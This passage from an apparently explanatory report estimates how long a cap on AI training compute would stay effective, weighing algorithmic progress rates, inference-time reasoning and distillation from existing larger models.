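| Half the proposal's rate, on a log scale | 1.7× | 11 |
| Newer recipes and data together, about 15× from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 14 |
| Newer recipes alone, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24× | 29 |

The third row follows Forethought's suggestion that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. The 1.9× in the second row is probably too high for the future because it comes mostly from the move to transformers, which developers under a cap would already be using. The last two rows exclude that move, but they come from budgets of at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and some methods save more at 10²⁴.

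If Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year continued under a cap, the wait would be less than three years. But that guess covers a period of growing budgets and includes gains from better data and later stages of training. Epoch AI expects a lack of training compute to seriously hinder fast progress, though it finds the evidence shaky. A cap would therefore probably remain effective for longer than the 3× assumption implies, but the range of plausible dates is very wide.

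A cap would also make new methods harder to find. Researchers could not run the large experiments that reveal when a method's advantage grows with scale, and they would have less reason to look for methods that help only above the limit. Forethought concludes that a strict cap would reduce the need to restrict research.

The same reasoning counts against plans that let training compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought gives the example of *AI 2040*, which would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10³² by 2035. If runs grew that much, methods that depend on scale would become more valuable and easier to notice, and it would be difficult to stop people from discovering them.

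If training were limited, developers could still improve a model by having it generate longer reasoning before it answers, which accounted for about half of the gain Ho and Berg measured. Developers could also use large models trained before the limit to train smaller ones.

### Catching up with an older model

Matching an existing model is usually much easier than building the first of its kind, because developers know that the result is possible and can study what worked. The rates of 60× and 16× a year that Scher estimated for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe this kind of catching up rather than how fast the compute needed for a new level of capability is falling.

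The price of using a language model has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected past and present prices for running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score had fallen by 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. After allowing for both, the study attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms.

Byrnes warns against treating this 3× as confirmation of Ho and colleagues' estimate for training or of Amodei's 4×, because the three numbers, though similar, measure different things. Byrnes thinks the cost of use has fallen mainly because of distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones. On this account, as the largest models improve, the small ones improve too and pass scores that once required a much bigger model.

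Epoch AI gives the example of a company whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOPs. Distillation can help the company reach the same capability again with less compute, but doesn't let it reach a higher capability with another 10²⁵ FLOPs, whereas a better architecture could do both.

Catching up could therefore remain cheap and fast even if better algorithms were discovered more slowly, as long as some company kept training larger models for others to learn from. If a cap stopped those larger runs, developers could still use existing models to teach new ones, and might match the existing models within the limit sooner than the table suggests. Going beyond them would depend on better algorithms, better data or letting models think longer when they are used.
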